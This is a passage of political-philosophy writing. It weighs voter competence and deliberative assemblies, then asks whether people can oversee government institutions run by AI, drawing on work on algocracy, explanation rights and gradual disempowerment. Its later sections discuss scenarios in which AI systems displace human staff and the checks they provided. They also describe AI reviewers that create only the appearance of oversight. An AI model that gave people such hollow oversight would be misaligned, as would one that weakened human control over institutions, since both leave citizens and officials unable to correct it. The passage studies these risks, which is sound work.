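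Hélène Landemore replied to this kind of argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large group can be wise even if most of its members are not. One reason is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, make independent errors, and all have the same chance of being right. If that chance is even slightly above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. At 51 percent, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent.

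The theorem also works in the other direction. If p is 49 percent, the larger group's majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Brennan thinks voters make systematic errors on many questions, in which case adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Voters who get their news from the same sources also share mistakes, like the correlated advisers in the example of second opinions.

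Landemore relies more on the different things people know. Her example is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror knows from growing up in a slum how people handle a switchblade, and another notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses. Twelve clever jurors with the same background might have missed both. The example is fictional, and it works because the jurors talk for hours, which voters seldom do.

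Brennan's proposal has a similar difficulty, because someone has to write the test, and Southern states once used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Even an honest test would probably give more votes to people who are already better off. Brennan accepts this, but answers that most people vote for what they believe is good for the country rather than for themselves. Dewey's point about the shoe is a good reply, because voters who sincerely want to help others may still not know what those people need. Brennan has shown that ignorance can do harm, but not that a government could measure competence fairly enough to remedy that harm.

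### Giving a few citizens time to learn

Landemore's argument works better for small groups that have time to talk, and these are easy to create. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method, the deliberative poll. Organizers survey randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question rival experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again.

In September 2019, 523 American voters discussed policy over a long weekend in Texas. The share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2024 that the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later.

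So ordinary people will change their minds on divisive questions when they have time and information, which neither Lippmann nor Converse's figures would lead us to expect. But the change may not be an improvement, and whoever chooses the briefing papers and the experts has much influence over it. The participants depended on insiders, as Lippmann said outsiders must, but they were better off than most outsiders because the insiders had to disagree in front of them and answer their questions.

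Most citizens will never attend such an event, but they can use its conclusions as a cue. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, to propose a voting system. The assembly's members, who had no political office or commercial interest to protect, met for most of a year and recommended a complicated system. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent it needed. Fred Cutler and colleagues found in 2008 that many people who knew little about the proposed system voted for it after learning that the assembly consisted of people like themselves.

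Governments can also ignore an assembly. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. The citizens made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. By then the citizens understood the proposals well, but they had no power to enact them, and French voters could not remove those who did until the next election.

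## Whether people can direct AI-run institutions they cannot follow

AI could put people in the opposite position from the members of France's climate assembly, with formal power over institutions whose work nobody can follow. Writers who worry that people will lose "human agency" in such a society may mean any of four powers:

- *Setting goals.* People decide what an institution is for, as when a parliament tells a benefits agency to support everyone who is too ill to work.
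- *Contesting decisions.* Someone who thinks a decision is wrong can object and have it changed.
- *Replacing whoever decides.* People can dismiss an official, end a contract or switch off a system.
- *Understanding.* People know how the institution reaches its decisions.

People can understand an institution and still lack the other powers, since a dictatorship could publish every rule it follows and still ignore its subjects. It is less clear whether they can keep those powers without understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni thought people cannot contest what they do not understand, and several philosophers have made similar arguments about government.

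### Rule by algorithm

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms collect and organize the information behind decisions, and so limit what people in the system can do. Officials may still sign the decisions. Many critics object that governments gather data secretly, but Danaher is more concerned that people may be unable to follow the reasoning even when nothing is secret. His argument has two premises:

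1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of government. He modeled the argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best. If good results alone made a government legitimate, those people should rule, but Estlund objects that citizens are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than experts to provide such reasons.

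Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything unless the software plots a route. He fears that public administration will become similarly hard to follow. He thinks citizens need to know more about a tax system than that it picks out likely evaders, and should be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail.

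The warehouse is a better example of dependence than of incomprehension. With an up-to-date list of locations, the workers could find items without the software's directions, even if they never learned why it had put each item where it did.

Danaher also doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to follow the algorithm, and if only a few experts can, citizens will have traded rule by algorithm for rule by experts. He responds to the objection that people already defer to experts in government by calling this deference a compromise that we should overcome if we can. His response makes AI look less like a new problem, because it implies that ordinary government already falls short of the standard in his first premise. It therefore fits the intensification view better than the discontinuity view.

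He does not recommend getting rid of the algorithms. They can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully built system might be less biased than the officials it replaces.

### What a person needs to know to object

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge. Her modern example is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire, and teachers could find nobody to explain them. Vredenburgh thinks bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way, so she defends a right to explanation against any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses AI.

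The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to say what the rules should be, plan their lives to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. To do these things, they must know the rules, the reasons for them and what usually helps a person meet them, but they do not need to know every step that led to a decision.

People may need to know only a little about how a system works to correct its mistakes. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments took a person's annual income and assumed they had earned it evenly through the year. If someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 two-week periods and nothing in the other 13, the system would assume they had earned $1,000 in every period, and might then demand repayment of benefits they had properly received while out of work. Once campaigners had publicized this method, people could correct such mistakes without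 a detailed explanation of their own cases.

But that system did simple arithmetic, and a trained network may not follow any rule its owner could publish. Vredenburgh suggests explaining complex models with simpler ones that give similar results. If that fails and the stakes are high, she would not allow opaque systems to impose harms or decide entitlements when people cannot learn how to meet the criteria. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can get the kind of explanation people want from automated systems, and proposes judging them by their outcomes.

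Good statistics on outcomes might show that an agency wrongly refuses 4 percent of claims, but not which ones. Appeals could identify them, because a tribunal can read an applicant's medical records, apply the law and decide the claim afresh without asking how the AI system reached its answer. People need to understand the rules and the evidence to contest a decision, but they can often do so without understanding the system.

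People also need to suspect that something is wrong. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who was turned down for a series of low-skill jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have this kind of help, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts. She also accepts that an explanation does not help someone who cannot appeal.

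In Indiana, people who lost benefits under an automated system received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". The reason was often simple enough for anyone to understand, but they no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which document or signature was missing.

### What the powerful owe everyone else

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that explanations are also owed to people whom a decision does not directly affect. He asks what power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. If an official with no authority to issue visas refuses one to an unqualified applicant, the applicant may have little to complain about. The rest of the community still has grounds to complain, because it is entitled to decide who exercises power and how.

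Lazar concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 residents at random as litter constables, notify them privately and keep no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter but cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority over you.

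But the town could solve this problem by issuing badges, and nobody would have to understand how the computer made its random choice. The example supports Lazar's claim that authority must be public, but gives little support to the idea that citizens must be able to understand the technology.

His other requirements are more demanding. Officials should apply rules consistently and treat like cases alike, which is hard to confirm when a model is opaque. Auditors could submit pairs of applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the results. This would catch the kinds of unfairness the auditors thought to test for, but might miss others.

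Some opacity comes from secrecy rather than the limits of human understanding. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that has informed decisions in American courts about whom to detain before trial. A company keeps the program's workings secret and could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by adopting a different definition of fairness. Lawmakers could end this secrecy without any advance in explaining neural networks.

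To replace a system, officials mainly need to know how well it works and who is responsible for it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that governments use. The only one that had been formally dismantled was SlimmeCheck, which city officials shut down after a series of bias audits. A bias audit can compare how a system treats different groups without explaining why it treats them that way.

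### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument, that people could lose control even of institutions they understood perfectly. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may be the more important influence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

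States have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, which has given governments a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states where AI does most of this work to countries that live on oil revenue. The governments of those countries depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

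People could lose control of institutions without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments would replace people because AI was cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind their competitors. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. If a government taxed the profits of AI and gave everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

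This claim is about participation, so better explanations alone would not answer it. Suppose a government replaced its police with machines that gave a full and truthful account of everything they did. Citizens would know exactly why the machines had broken up a protest, but there would be no officers who might have refused to do it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-run government to be hard to understand, which would make the problem worse, but most of their argument does not depend on this.

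Kulveit and colleagues may underrate voting. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has stayed a democracy since it discovered oil in 1969, although it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections work only because officials and soldiers accept the results. A government with an army of obedient machines would have less reason to leave office after losing an election.

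### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this one treat the public as too passive. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and nobody organizes effectively to stop the process. Jedlička lists social mechanisms that they leave out or neglect:

- People act on what they believe AI will do, which may differ from what it does.
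- They form movements, and others form movements against them.
- Early choices can become hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846.
- Countries with different institutions adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.
- People may resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

Jedlička expects different places to have different futures, some with serious conflict, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that every country will follow the same path, but not yet a reason to think that resistance will succeed. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that their direct effects were often short-lived.

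More recently, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike won limits on studios' use of AI, but it worked because the studios still needed writers. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people will lose this kind of leverage as AI replaces them. The two papers are therefore more compatible than they look. Jedlička gives reasons to expect people to fight for their place in institutions, but they would have to do so early, while they still have leverage.

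### Oversight that only looks like oversight

People may also see no need to resist. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox". A decision by a system with a known objective can look fairer than an official's personal judgment. It may look fairest in matters too complex for people to check, where oversight is weakest. Formal appeals could add to the false impression. If other AI systems review the objections and almost never uphold them, people may feel heard even though nobody has listened to them.

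Sahoo argues this without evidence of how people actually judge such decisions. The paper's simulations of institutional decline do not supply that evidence, because they depend on assumed rates at which organizations lose their skills. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite, that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. Both could be true of different people. An applicant who loses her benefits will want a reason, while a taxpayer who reads that an objective system is now catching fraud may not ask for one. Researchers could test this by showing people the same refusal and telling some that an official made it and others that an unsupervised system did.

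Having a person approve each decision might not help much. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Ben Green's warning that a "human in the loop" can seem to satisfy legal and philosophical principles, although there is no empirical evidence that it improves decisions. A clerk with 30 seconds to approve each refusal is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

### Voters and central bankers

Supporters of the continuity view have a good reply to much of this. Few voters can follow monetary policy, the setting of interest rates to control inflation, but elected governments appoint central bankers and can change their instructions. In 2018 New Zealand's parliament told its central bank to support employment as well as keep prices stable. Voters changed the government in 2023, and the new one removed the employment goal before the end of the year. Voters could help choose between these goals without knowing how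 the bank forecasts inflation.

Even so, people who set goals need to know roughly what is possible and whether an institution is meeting the goals it already has. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that systems that retrieve, rank and summarize information for a government can become the real center of power, because they influence what officials see and what becomes the default. A minister who learned about the benefits agency only from its own AI could set the agency's goals freely and still be badly misled. The minister could guard against this without understanding the AI, by also listening to claimants, journalists and independent statisticians.

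Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the comparison with central banks has limits. Delegation works when those who delegate can monitor an institution, assess its performance and take its powers back. Legislators can do this with a central bank because the gap in expertise is bounded and they can hire their own economists. If a superintelligent system had a limited role in government, Rost argues, checks that normally work separately would begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee the system. If parliament, the courts and the press all had to ask AI whether a policy had worked, they would not be independent checks.

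This is a serious problem for the continuity reply, but only for decisions that people cannot judge. An experienced caseworker can usually tell whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit.

### An invented comparison

A hypothetical country has an ordinary central bank, where a committee of nine people sets the interest rate, and a benefits agency run by AI. The agency receives 10,000 claims every working day. It used to employ 1,000 caseworkers, who each decided ten a day. Now an opaque AI system decides every claim, and the agency has 40 employees. The last two columns of the table change one thing at a time, to separate the effects of opacity from the effects of having so few people.

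| | Central bank | AI-run agency | Same agency with a fully explainable system | Same agency with an opaque system that advises 1,000 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can parliament summon to explain? | The governor and the committee | The director, who can explain the rules but not how the system applied them | The director, who can explain both | Caseworkers, who can explain their decisions but not the system's advice |
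| Could staff refuse an order? | Yes | Hardly, since the system does the work | Hardly | Yes |
| Could a rival check the work? | Yes, outside economists can | Only the results, and only with trained people | Reasoning and results, but still with trained people | Yes, former caseworkers could |
| Could the institution run without the system? | Yes, with less information | No, its staff could decide at most 4 percent of claims | No | Yes, if the caseworkers stay in practice |

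The director has difficulty explaining decisions mostly because the AI is opaque. But even an AI that explained itself perfectly would have nothing at stake, whereas human operators know beforehand that they may have to answer for what they do, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out.

When AI replaces the caseworkers, the agency loses the people who could refuse an order. If a minister had secretly told the old agency to reject every claim from a district that had voted for the opposition, hundreds of caseworkers would have had to cooperate, and any of them could have told a journalist. In the new agency, perhaps two engineers would know. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) collects ways institutions have deliberately given people the power to refuse, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment or letting any worker on an offshore oil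 rig stop unsafe work. The agency could require several officials to approve any change to the system's instructions, which would restore part of this protection without bringing back all the caseworkers.

The absence of people also leaves the institution unable to run without the system, which weakens the power to replace whoever decides. Parliament could legally switch the system off, but 9,600 claims a day would then go undecided. It would still have some choice, because it could buy a different AI system, as long as competing suppliers existed and did not all sell versions of the same model.

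People could find an AI system's mistakes even if the system were not explainable, though an explainable one would let a rival find the cause of a mistake. Suppose an independent office employed 50 caseworkers to decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the system's answers. In 20 working days they would get through 10,000 claims. If they disagreed with the system on 4 percent, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 percentage points. Some of the disagreements would be the caseworkers' own mistakes, so a tribunal would have to review the cases where they and the system disagreed.

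The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agency, because a central bank makes one decision for everyone, which no individual can appeal. The central bank would also lose some of its advantages if its committee began approving whatever rate an AI system recommended and outside economists relied on the same system. Parliament could still summon the governor but would learn much less from the answers.
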